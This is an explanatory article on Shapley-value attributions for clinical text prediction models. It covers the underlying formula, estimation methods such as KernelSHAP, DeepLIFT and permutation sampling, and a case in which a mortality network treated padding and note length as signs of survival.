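# Shapley-value explanations of clinical predictions from text, and the risk of reading padding and note length as medical reasons

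## What does a Shapley value say about a single prediction?

Nurses and doctors record much of a hospital stay as free text. A neural network can use that text to make predictions, such as the probability that a patient will die in intensive care. A clinician who receives a prediction will usually want to know what in the notes produced it. Shapley values are among the most common tools for answering this question. They divide a single prediction among its inputs, giving each word a number, called an attribution, that measures how far it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

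Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020), in *ISeeU2*, trained a network of this kind on nursing notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care for 16,970 patients at a Boston hospital, 1,659 of whom died. The network reached an AUROC of 0.86. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.) They then computed approximate Shapley values for the inputs, and most of the filler that their software had added to short notes counted as evidence of survival. Filler has no medical content, but its amount depends on how much the nurses wrote.

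A text model takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, for example, "extubated" (taken off a breathing tube) becomes the three tokens "ex", "tub" and "ated". The network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Many networks also need every input to have the same length, which Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez set at 500 words. They cut longer notes to that length, which is called truncation, and added filler tokens to shorter ones, which is called padding. Some networks have a padding mask, which marks the filler positions so that the calculation leaves them out.

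The length of a note is metadata, a fact about the record, like its timing or template, rather than part of what it says about the patient. A pattern in the data is an artefact if it comes from how people recorded or processed the data and not from the patient's condition. A network that relies on an artefact may have learned a shortcut, which is a rule that predicts well on the training data but that nobody should expect to hold elsewhere.

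### The formula

The mathematics is older than the networks. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, published a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is taking part. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the problem with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. To find what one employee deserves, take every group of colleagues who might be there, work out how much the profit rises when this employee joins them, and form a weighted average of the rises:

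$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all players, and $n$ is their number. $S$ is any group that leaves out player $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is its size. The function $v$ gives the worth of a group, so the square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is the worth of the group with $i$ minus its worth without $i$. The sign $\sum$ means adding up the results for all such groups, and the exclamation mark means factorial ($3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$, and $0! = 1$). The result, $\phi_i$, is the Shapley value of player $i$.

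If the players arrive one at a time and all orders are equally likely, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. There are $n!$ possible orders, and this happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them. With three players, $i$ arrives first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and second, after a particular one of the others, in a sixth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

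The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the winnings that has all four of these properties. Efficiency means that the values add up to the worth of the full group, where the empty group is worth zero. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every group get equal values. The null player property means that a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero. Additivity means that if two games with the same players are added together, each player's value is the sum of their values in the separate games. Shapley himself used three axioms, the first of which covers both efficiency and the null player, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*.

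These are reasonable requirements for a rule that divides money, but they are less obviously what a clinician needs from an explanation. The first problem is the meaning of "group".

### From a prediction to a game

As Chen and colleagues point out, a machine learning model first has to be turned into a game of this sort. The players can be the tokens of the note, and the winnings are the model's output. The formula also needs the output for every subset of the tokens, but a network built for 500 inputs will not run with some of them missing. Somebody therefore has to choose a reference input, called the baseline, to represent absent tokens.

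*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applies Shapley values to individual predictions from any type of classifier. Earlier general methods hid one input at a time and recorded the change in the prediction. The paper shows why this can fail using the expression "1 OR 1", which stays true when either input is hidden because the other is enough to make it true. Hiding one input at a time therefore wrongly suggests that neither matters. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a hidden input take each of its possible values with equal probability. With both inputs hidden, three of the four combinations are true, so the expected answer is 3/4. Revealing either input raises it to 1. The Shapley formula divides this gain of 1/4 equally, giving each input 1/8.

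The name SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing explanation methods shared one form, a constant plus one term for each input, and proved that only one choice of terms meets three conditions. The constant and the terms must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, that input's term must not fall. These terms are the Shapley values. In SHAP, the constant is the average prediction, which is the prediction to expect before knowing anything about the patient. Each value is the change in the expected prediction when one input becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could become known. SHAP now refers both to this family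 of methods and to the software that estimates the values. The values have to be estimated for text because a note of 500 tokens has $2^{500}$ subsets, too many to evaluate.

The proof of uniqueness applies only after the game has been fixed, so it can give a false sense of security. It doesn't determine the baseline, and researchers choose different ones. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) replaces absent words with padding, while Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez used the average embedding. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value that define "absent" differently and can credit different inputs.

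### "Denies pain"

Clinical notes often state what a patient does not have. In the notes used for *FastContext* (2019), a program that detects such statements, more than a fifth of the disorders mentioned were negated. In an invented example, a model predicts death from a note of two tokens, "denies pain". Its output is measured as the change in log-odds from the baseline prediction, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$. With neither token present, the change is 0. "Pain" alone gives 2, "denies" alone gives 0, and the two together give 0.2, so the model handles the negation almost perfectly.

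Two tokens can arrive in two orders:

| Order | "pain" adds | "denies" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "pain" first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0.2 − 2 = −1.8 |
| "denies" first | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1.1 | −0.9 |

The values sum to 0.2, as the efficiency property requires. The word "pain" has the largest attribution in the note, and it counts towards a prediction of death, although the patient has no pain and the model's output barely changed.

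The arithmetic is correct. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that the Shapley value is equivalent to splitting every interaction equally among the inputs involved. They split it equally because the interaction would not exist if any one of those inputs were missing. If the effects of the two words simply added up, the pair would be worth 2. It is worth 0.2, so the interaction is −1.8, and half of that is assigned to each word. "Pain" therefore scores 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and "denies" scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The score for "pain" is an average, and half its weight comes from a note that no nurse wrote, in which "pain" appears without "denies".

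The split can also give a symptom the opposite sign. In the two-word game, "pain" would score below zero if the pair lowered the log-odds by more than 2. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez found a real case in which a symptom seemed to have the wrong sign. "Melena", black stool from bleeding in the gut, was among the words that counted toward survival for one patient, but the phrase in the note was "wo melena", meaning without melena.

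Deleting words one at a time gives different numbers from Shapley values. Deleting "pain" from the full note lowers the log-odds by 0.2, and deleting "denies" instead raises them by 1.8. This picks out "denies" as the word that matters, which is closer to how a clinician would read the sentence, but the two contributions (0.2 and −1.8) no longer add up to the prediction. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) explains that removal measures whether a word is necessary in its full context, while a Shapley value allocates a share of the total change. In the paper's example, a model responds only when both "costs" and a price are present, with an effect of 2. Each gets a Shapley value of 1, so the word that only supplies context gets as much credit as the price.

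*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used emergency triage vignettes with clinical warning signs planted in known sentences. Of the words that single deletion ranked highest, 55 to 56% were in those sentences, compared with 48 to 49% for two Shapley methods and about 33% for a random ranking. The paper attributes the lower Shapley figures to the methods spreading credit over all the words that occur together, when most vignettes held only one or two warning signs. The test measures agreement with a human's idea of the important words, so it does not show that the Shapley values misdescribe the model.

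One remedy is to treat a phrase as a single player. "Denies pain" would then get +0.2, which would resolve the puzzle. *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction* reports values for whole phrases, and "no pneumothorax" (no air trapped around the lung) lowers the predicted risk of death, as one would hope. However, somebody must decide which words belong together.

### One patient or many, log-odds or probability

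The attributions described so far are local, meaning that each explains one prediction for one patient. Global attributions summarise many predictions, usually by averaging the size of each input's values over all patients, ignoring plus and minus signs. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* ranked terms in Chinese progress notes this way, for a model that detects reasons for giving treatment to prevent stomach bleeding. "Fracture" and "bleeding" ranked high, as did "meniscus injury" (a knee problem), which the study marks as a possible artefact.

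A global list helps readers notice oddities like that one, but it leaves out the context that a word's effect depends on. "Pain" could top the list for a hospital where most patients deny having any. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* raises the same concern about transformers, the networks behind most current language models. They evaluate each token together with the tokens around it, so a token has no fixed effect on the output, which limits how far its Shapley values generalise.

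The scale also matters because many tools report attributions in log-odds, and the same change in log-odds produces different changes in probability at different levels of risk. Adding 2 raises a 50% risk to 88%, but a 1% risk only to 7%. In *Improving the Performance of Outcome Prediction for Inpatients With Acute Myocardial Infarction*, the attributions for one heart attack patient who died moved the model's score from an average of −3.739 to −0.499. These scores are negative, so they cannot be probabilities. Read as log-odds, they correspond to a rise in risk from about 2% to about 38%.

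Readers also can't convert the attributions from log-odds to probabilities one by one. Suppose the baseline risk in the "denies pain" example is 9.8%, the death rate in the *ISeeU2* data. Adding the 1.1 for "pain" to the baseline log-odds and converting the result to a probability gives a rise of 14.8 percentage points. Computing the Shapley values on the probability scale from the start gives "pain" 18.3 points and "denies" −16.4. Both calculations are correct, but they answer slightly different questions, so a chart of Shapley values that does not name its scale is hard to interpret.

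### What the number describes

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that if the inputs are independent and the baseline is the average patient, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. A patient with an average heart rate therefore gets an attribution of zero for heart rate. This zero means that the patient's heart rate matches the baseline, not that the model ignores heart rate or that heart rate is medically unimportant.

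Shapley values also reflect a model's mistakes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a classifier on data whose inputs had no connection with the outcome. It found patterns anyway, and the attributions showed them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider this correct behaviour because the method is meant to show what a model has learned, whether or not that knowledge is sound. Richter-Pechanski, Wiesenbach and colleagues (2024) computed Shapley values for tokens in German doctors' letters. In *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning*, they distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing a human finds it. An attribution that credits padding with a patient's survival is implausible, but it may still be faithful.

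The +1.1 for "pain" is the average change in the network's output when that token is added, taken over all the orders in which the tokens could be added and measured from a baseline that someone chose. It does not show whether pain makes a patient more likely to die.

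## How are Shapley values computed for a network that reads text or time series?

Because a note of 500 tokens has $2^{500}$ subsets, all practical methods approximate the Shapley values. Some treat the network as a black box and run it on a random sample of subsets. According to Chen and colleagues, these estimates are generally right on average but change from one run to the next. Other methods use the network's internal structure. They are much faster, and most give the same answer every time, but that answer can be consistently wrong.

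### Random orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition most directly. The software draws a random order of the tokens and starts from the baseline, with every token absent. It adds the tokens back one at a time in that order, runs the network after each step, and credits the change in the output to the token just added. After many orders, it averages the changes for each token. The user supplies the note, the network, a baseline and the number of orders, and gets back one number per token. Each number has a random error that shrinks as the number of orders grows. For a note of 500 tokens, 25 orders take about 12,500 runs of the network.

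The changes within any one order add up to the difference between the full prediction and the baseline prediction. An estimate from a single order therefore satisfies the efficiency property, which makes efficiency a poor check on the estimate. In the "denies pain" example, one order gives 2 and −1.8 and the other gives 0.2 and 0. Both pairs sum to the correct 0.2, but neither pair gives the Shapley values.

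One improvement that takes little computation is to follow each random order with its reverse. In the two-word example, a single such pair gives the exact answer. Another is to estimate each input separately and spend more runs on those whose contributions vary most. Chen and colleagues compared such variants on tables of data. Separate estimation did best with 280 inputs, but not with 10 or 79. They suspected that larger sets of inputs contain many with almost no effect, which this approach can quickly set aside. They tested this by adding 100 useless inputs to the smallest dataset, and the methods that adapt in this way were affected least. Clinical notes probably resemble the larger tables, since most words in a note have little effect on any one prediction.

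### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found a way to get Shapley values out of linear regression. Their method, KernelSHAP, draws random subsets of the tokens, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per token. The coefficients are the attributions. The fit gives a subset with $s$ of the $n$ tokens present the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

where $\binom{n}{s}$ is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty subset and for the full note, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly at both. Lundberg and Lee prove that, with these weights and all subsets included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. For "denies pain", the two coefficients must sum to 0.2 while coming as close as possible to 2 for "pain" alone and 0 for "denies" alone. The best fit is 1.1 and −0.9, which misses each target by 0.9.

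KernelSHAP uses only a sample of subsets, and its weights favour those with very few or nearly all of the tokens. If it samples in proportion to these weights, more than a fifth of the subsets of a 500-token note will contain ten tokens or fewer, compared with about 2% under permutation sampling. KernelSHAP's attributions therefore depend heavily on how the network responds to nearly empty notes. If the software fills the gaps with padding, these inputs contain as much padding as a real note of ten words.

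The sampling error can also be large. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a restaurant-review classifier several times, changing only the random seed. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that two runs ranked the words in the same order and 0 means no relation between the rankings.

| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared words in the top five | Seconds per review |
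|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

Agreement between runs fell as the texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. The usual measure of numerical error, the average squared difference between runs, did not reveal the problem. With only 25 subsets it rounded to zero, even though the rank correlation was 0.04. A chart of the "top five words" in a long clinical note may therefore reflect the random seed as much as the network, unless its maker checked that a second run gave the same words.

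### Passing differences back through the layers

DeepLIFT avoids sampling. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) run the network twice, once on the actual input and once on the baseline, which they call the reference. They record how much each unit differs between the two runs. They then divide the difference in the output among the units of the layer below, and so on down to the inputs.

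A typical unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and puts the result through a curve, $y = f(z)$. If $\Delta$ denotes a difference from the baseline run, the simplest version of the method gives input $i$ the contribution

$$C_i = w_i\,\Delta x_i \times \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}$$

The first part is the input's share of the change in the sum. The fraction rescales that share into a change in the unit's output, hence the name "Rescale rule". The contributions add up to $\Delta y$. Dividing $C_i$ by $\Delta x_i$ gives a multiplier. Multipliers combine across layers like derivatives in the chain rule, so a single backward pass is enough for the whole network.

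Differences from a baseline can capture effects that ordinary gradients miss. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input. If either of two warning signs is enough to push a unit to its maximum, and both are present, a tiny change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. DeepLIFT compares the unit with a baseline in which both signs are absent and gives each sign half the credit.

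The method is still an approximation, as the negation example shows. The most common curve in modern networks, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A single ReLU unit with weight 2 for "pain" and −1.8 for "denies" reproduces the "denies pain" game, since it outputs 2 for "pain" alone, 0 for "denies" alone and 0.2 for both. With both words present, $\Delta z$ and $\Delta y$ are both 0.2, so the fraction is 1 and the Rescale rule gives "pain" 2 and "denies" −1.8. These values have the right sum but are about twice the size of the Shapley values, 1.1 and −0.9.

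Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative parts of the sum as two players and averages their contributions over the two possible orders of adding them. For this unit it gives exactly 1.1 and −0.9. *ISeeU* (2019) uses this rule to explain an intensive-care mortality network, and Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez also used DeepLIFT for the network that treated padding as evidence of survival. With more inputs and layers, RevealCancel no longer matches the Shapley values exactly. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows that the Rescale rule differs from the full calculation because it finds the exact Shapley value for the curve alone, then passes that value back as if everything before the curve were linear.

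DeepSHAP combines this backward pass with SHAP's definition of an absent input. In the original version, Lundberg and Lee used the average input as the baseline and assumed that the inputs are independent and the network close to linear. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) that a single average baseline is not correct for a non-linear network. Their version computes the attributions against many real examples, one at a time, and averages the results. The choice of examples determines what the attributions explain. When they explained a 74-year-old man's mortality forecast by comparing him with the general population, age and sex were prominent. When they compared him only with older men, the effect of sex disappeared and physical activity mattered much more.

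GradientSHAP uses gradients at many points. For each draw, it picks a random example as the baseline and a random point on the straight line between that example's embeddings and the note's. It computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between the two sets of embeddings, then averages the results over many draws. Most of these points, such as one 40% of the way from filler to "pain", don't correspond to any text. For the ReLU unit above, with a baseline of zeros, GradientSHAP gives 2 and −1.8, because the unit is active all along the line. The Rescale rule gives the same values, and neither method matches the Shapley values, so agreement between two fast methods is weak evidence that either is accurate.

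### What replaces a missing token?

All these methods need the network's output for notes with words missing. There are several ways to remove a word, and each can create an input unlike anything in the training data.

Deleting a word shortens the note and moves every later word to a new position, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the deleted word. Software can instead replace the word with a mask token, a special symbol used in the early training of BERT-family networks, when they learn to guess hidden words. That training hides only about 15% of the tokens, whereas Shapley calculations often hide half of them or nearly all. If the network was later trained to predict outcomes from complete notes, that training may not have included the symbol.

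An average embedding keeps the length and the positions, but it doesn't correspond to any word. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in tabular data, where averaging a male/female variable gives an intermediate value that no patient has. Padding is another common replacement, which Yang and colleagues used in their experiments. It works much like deletion if the network ignores padding, but if the network has learned something from padding, each replacement also adds a signal.

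Using real words from other patients' notes avoids artificial symbols, but the resulting text is usually nonsense, such as half a sentence about a chest drain followed by half a sentence about diet. The network still predicts a risk for this text, although it was never trained on patient outcomes for such texts. That prediction is included in the average in the same way as predictions for real notes.

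One remedy is to fill the gaps with text that fits the remaining words, for example using a language model. This makes the inputs more realistic, but it changes what the attributions mean. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Filling gaps realistically still gave body mass index a high attribution, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. In a note, a word that has no effect on the network's output could similarly receive a high attribution because it tends to appear beside one that does. Chen and colleagues see a use for unrealistic inputs, since they help distinguish the variables a model depends on from those that are only correlated with them. Knowing which variables the model depends on is usually more useful for finding its errors. Realistic filling also needs a second model, whose accuracy is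 hard to check.

Developers can also hide random tokens during training so that the network learns to handle gaps, but this doesn't help a hospital explain a network it already has.

### Groups of words and stretches of time

Grouping inputs reduces computation and can avoid some of the strangest word combinations. The Owen value, the grouping method with the firmest basis in game theory, uses only the orders in which the members of a group are added one right after another. If "chest" and "pain" form a group in "denies chest pain", the two orders that put "denies" between them are excluded, leaving four of the six. The group's total value is the same as if it had been treated as a single input.

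PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP software, applies this idea to a tree of nested groups, such as words within phrases within sentences, and divides the credit from the top down. With a balanced tree, the number of network runs grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each added token. Users normally cap the runs below that number, and the software uses them on the groups that seem to matter most. If it reaches the cap before splitting a group, it divides that group's credit equally among its tokens. A word can then have a sizeable attribution merely because it is in an influential sentence.

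The tree also reflects a choice about which words belong together. In a list such as "denies fever, cough, vomiting or chest pain", a tree that groups words by commas and proximity may separate "denies" from "chest pain".

Records of vital signs and laboratory tests pose the same problem of size, since twenty measurements an hour for 48 hours make 960 values. TimeSHAP, a 2021 method for networks that read events in sequence, applies KernelSHAP at different levels of detail. The players can be whole variables, whole time steps or single values. Because many such networks depend mostly on recent events, TimeSHAP first looks for a point before which all the steps combined have little effect, and treats those steps as one player. This greatly reduces computation, but it can hide two early events whose effects cancel.

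WindowSHAP (2023) groups neighbouring time steps of each variable into windows. Eight-hour windows would reduce the 960 values to 120 players. The windows can have a fixed length, slide along the record, or become narrower where the attributions are large. All three versions assume that a window is a sensible unit. If a patient's record ends partway through a window, that window's single attribution combines the effects of real measurements and padding.

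### Long notes and large language models

Another way to save time, called amortised estimation, is to do most of the computation in advance. In 2023 Yang and colleagues computed attributions for thousands of texts by permutation sampling and trained a second network to predict them from the text alone. The second network produced attributions for a new text in under 50 milliseconds. On restaurant reviews, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from permutation sampling, compared with 0.51 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it did worse than KernelSHAP (0.42 against 0.60).

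Its outputs are stable, but they are predictions of an explanation, based on patterns in other texts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss uncommon words, which would be a serious weakness in medicine, where a rare diagnosis may be the most important word in the note. They suggest using its output as a starting point and refining it with a few random orders for the text being explained.

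Large language models complicate the calculation further because they usually produce text instead of a number and can answer the same prompt differently each time. TokenSHAP, from 2024, estimates the importance of each token in a prompt by random sampling. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that this sampling makes the results unstable, and that the TokenSHAP paper did not examine whether the Shapley properties still hold. They worked out which properties hold for four ways of calculating the values. Their example was a prompt that lists a hypothetical patient's symptoms and asks for the most likely disease, with each symptom as a player.

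| Calculation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls for $n$ inputs | Calls for 10 symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula, new answer every time | no | yes | yes | $n \cdot 2^n$ | 10,240 |
| Full formula, stored answers | yes | yes | yes | $2^n$ | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of $w$ inputs | no | no | yes | $(n-w+1) \cdot 2^w$ | 64 with $w = 3$ |
| Removing one input at a time | no | yes | yes | $n+1$ | 11 |

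Efficiency fails in the first row because its proof adds and subtracts the worth of each group of symptoms once, and these terms don't cancel if the model gives two different answers to the same prompt. Storing the first answer and reusing it restores efficiency and requires fewer model calls. But the stored answer is still random, so users may think the model is more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency.

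The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player also need careful reading, because Naudot and colleagues define both properties in terms of the observed answers. Under the null player property, a symptom's attribution is zero if adding it never changes the measured result. But when the model generates a new answer each time, a symptom with no real influence can still receive a non-zero attribution by chance.

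Only the sliding window and the removal of one input at a time take little enough computation to use on a long note. The window can reveal interactions only between neighbouring inputs, because everything outside it stays in the prompt. If "denies" and "pain" are too far apart to share a window, the method never tests one with the other removed, so for that pair it gives the same result as removing one word at a time.

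Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on prompts with four to ten symptoms, using one OpenAI model. The version with stored answers stayed closest to the full formula, while the results from removing one symptom at a time varied considerably with the number of symptoms. They measured the worth of a reduced prompt by how similar its answer was to the answer to the full prompt. A high attribution therefore means that a symptom helped keep the answer close to the original, not that it made a disease more probable, even in the model's own estimate.

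### Shapley values in ordinary clinical studies

Anaesthetists grade patients before surgery from class I (healthy) to classes IV and V (life in danger). Chung, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, trained several models to predict the grade from notes written before 61,503 procedures. One was BioClinicalBERT, a network whose early training included clinical notes. It reached an average AUROC of 0.845. The network accepts only 512 tokens, so about three quarters of the notes were truncated. Shapley values cannot show whether the missing text contained anything important. A simpler model that read the whole note reached 0.865.

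Chung and colleagues examined the 40 worst errors, in which the network predicted class I and the anaesthetist had recorded class IV or V, or the reverse. Three other anaesthetists graded the same text, and their grades differed from the network's prediction by about one class on average, while the original grades differed by three. Some of the errors were therefore probably mistakes in the record. In one such case, the attributions showed that a normal consciousness score and the absence of injuries on examination had lowered the predicted severity.

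Other attributions were less direct. An injection of heparin under the skin raised the predicted class, but the drug prevents blood clots in patients confined to bed, so it mainly indicates that someone is already in hospital. A collapsed lung also seemed to count towards class I, and repeated mentions of a cut eyelid had inconsistent attributions. Chung and colleagues conclude that the attributions "logically support model predictions", but they based this on reading examples, which tests plausibility and not faithfulness. They also say that a haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) of 33 was a normal finding that supported class I, although 33 is below the usual adult range. The main article names the SHAP software but not the estimator, so readers can't tell what replaced the absent words. *Comparison of NLP machine learning models with human physicians* presents similar charts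 for the same grading task, with high values for "moyamoya disease" (a narrowing of arteries in the brain) and "infarction".

Token methods also work on records that are not prose. Bhattacharyay, Milosevic and colleagues (2022), in *The leap to ordinal*, used a network to predict recovery after brain injury for 1,550 intensive-care patients. They turned 1,151 kinds of information into tokens, including separate tokens for missing values so that the network could learn from gaps. The physicians' own early prognoses ranked highest by Shapley value, so the network's predictions partly repeated a judgement the doctors had already made.

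A large attribution doesn't mean that the input is necessary for the model's predictions, as a study of child psychiatry referrals illustrates. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) predicted six kinds of decision for 656 patients from the referral note, age, sex and referring department. Their model, logistic regression on word frequencies, was linear, so the Shapley values needed no elaborate approximation. For five of the six decisions, the note text accounted for 44.6 to 66.4% of the total size of the attributions.

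Güneysu and Benk Ayaz then trained the models with and without the text on older records and compared them on newer ones. Adding the text changed the main accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, by between −0.061 and +0.084, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. They warn that the large share attributed to text is not evidence that text improves prediction, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

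The results can differ so much for two reasons. First, the text may repeat what the other inputs already reveal, as intensive care notes often do. Second, the text's share depends on how the attributions are added up. Its total is the sum of the absolute values of the contributions from individual words and word pairs. Two words that contribute +0.5 and −0.5 for the same patient therefore add 1 to the total for text, even though they cancel out in the prediction.

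## How was a mortality model found to be reading padding?

Neural networks usually process texts in batches, and the software stores each batch as a table with one row per text. The rows must all be the same length, which the developer chooses. *Bidirectional Recurrent Models for Offensive Tweet Classification* (2019) describes this choice as a trade-off, since a low limit cuts words from long texts and a high limit adds more filler to short ones. The study used a limit of 50 words per tweet. Losing words had an obvious drawback, but it was unclear whether the filler would affect the models at all.

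That depends on the type of network. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez used a type that can, in effect, count the filler.

### How a convolutional network can count filler

A convolutional network slides a short window along the text. At each position, a set of filters turns the embeddings inside the window into numbers, so a filter can learn to respond strongly to a phrase such as "guaiac pos" (blood found in the stool) wherever it occurs. The filters process filler in the same way. The filler token has an embedding like any other token, so a window that contains nothing else makes a given filter produce a fixed number:

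$$c = \max\Bigl(0,\; b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \cdot e_{\text{pad}}\Bigr)$$

Here $k$ is the width of the window, $e_{\text{pad}}$ is the embedding of the filler token, $w_j$ holds the filter's weights for the $j$-th place in the window, and $b$ is a constant. Taking the maximum with zero is the ReLU step. $c$ is the same for every window of pure filler and every patient.

In many networks the next step is a dense layer, which has a separate weight for each position. If the first $p$ positions contain only filler, and their weights are $u_1$ to $u_p$, they add this amount to the layer's sum:

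$$c\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_p)$$

The padding's contribution to the prediction depends on the amount of padding and on nothing else about the patient. If the weights are roughly equal, this contribution grows in proportion to $p$, so it is effectively a count of the padding. Unequal weights can produce other patterns, such as a jump at a particular note length.

Suppose a network has 500 positions, $c$ is 0.5, each weight is −0.01, and the sum goes directly into the log-odds of death. A 200-word note has 300 filler tokens, which lower the log-odds by 1.5. A 400-word note has 100, which lower them by 0.5. If the words in the two notes contribute equally, the predicted odds of death are nearly two-thirds lower for the patient with the shorter note. When patients with shorter notes survive more often in the training data, training will tend to produce weights like these because they reduce the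 network's errors. The training procedure does not distinguish filler from words.

Filling the gaps with zeros does not prevent this. The zero is usually the filler's number in the vocabulary, and the network looks up an embedding for it. Even if that embedding is all zeros, the constant $b$ remains. *Convolutional Neural Network Architectures for Matching Natural Language Sentences* (2015) addressed this with a gate that sets a filter's output to zero wherever its whole input is zero, an early form of padding mask. An ordinary convolution has no such gate, as a programmer pointed out in *Conv1D on word embeddings*, a question on a software forum.

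The amount of padding reveals a note's length, and a layer after the convolution can use that information if it has a weight for each position. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) treats padding as harmless, noting that it has little influence on a convolution and comparing it to silence at the end of a recording. Padding does have little influence on the filter outputs at the real words, except near the boundary with the padding.

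There is evidence that convolutional networks trained on images learn to detect filler. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes units that respond to the zeros software adds around a picture's border, and argues that most networks trained with such a constant border contain them. The analogy to text is loose, because the border is the same for every picture and so reveals position rather than size. According to the paper, developers have tolerated the resulting bias because networks with constant padding score better as long as the training and test data come from the same source. For the same reason, a hospital that tests a model only on its own records could miss a reliance on filler.

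### Pooling, recurrent networks and attention

Some networks average the filter outputs over all positions before the final layers, instead of giving each position its own weight. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* presents this step, global average pooling, as a way to remove the dependence on length. It does so only if the average leaves out the filler. Otherwise, with $p$ filler positions out of $n$ and an average of $\bar{h}$ over the real words, the result is

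$$\frac{p}{n}\,c + \Bigl(1 - \frac{p}{n}\Bigr)\bar{h}$$

so more filler pulls the average closer to $c$.

Max pooling keeps only the largest output, so filler matters only if $c$ is larger than every output the words produce. If it is, one window of pure filler has the same effect as hundreds. Including filler can slightly raise accuracy, which makes the mistake harder to notice. In *No Training Required* (2019), a comparison of methods for representing sentences, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was right 84.4% of the time when the pool included filler and 83.9% when it did not. The paper includes a warning to other researchers to be careful with padding.

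Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, read the tokens in order and update a running state after each one. Every filler token causes another update unless a mask makes the network skip it. Zhu and Chollet, in *Understanding masking & padding*, explain how this works in Keras, the library that Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez used to prepare their notes. The developer has to switch the mask on in the embedding layer, which then passes it to any later layer that can use it. A custom layer discards the mask by default, because passing it on may not be safe. A network can therefore lose its mask partway through even if the developer created one.

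Transformers use attention, in which each token's new representation is a weighted average over all the tokens. The network computes a score $s_t$ for each position $t$ and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1. The padding mask $m_t$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for filler, and it enters the conversion like this:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp\bigl(s_t - \kappa(1 - m_t)\bigr)}{\sum_{r} \exp\bigl(s_r - \kappa(1 - m_r)\bigr)}$$

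Because $\kappa$ is very large, the weight of a filler token is practically zero. In a text with one word that scores 1 and four filler tokens that score 0, the word gets 40% of the weight without a mask and all of it with a mask.

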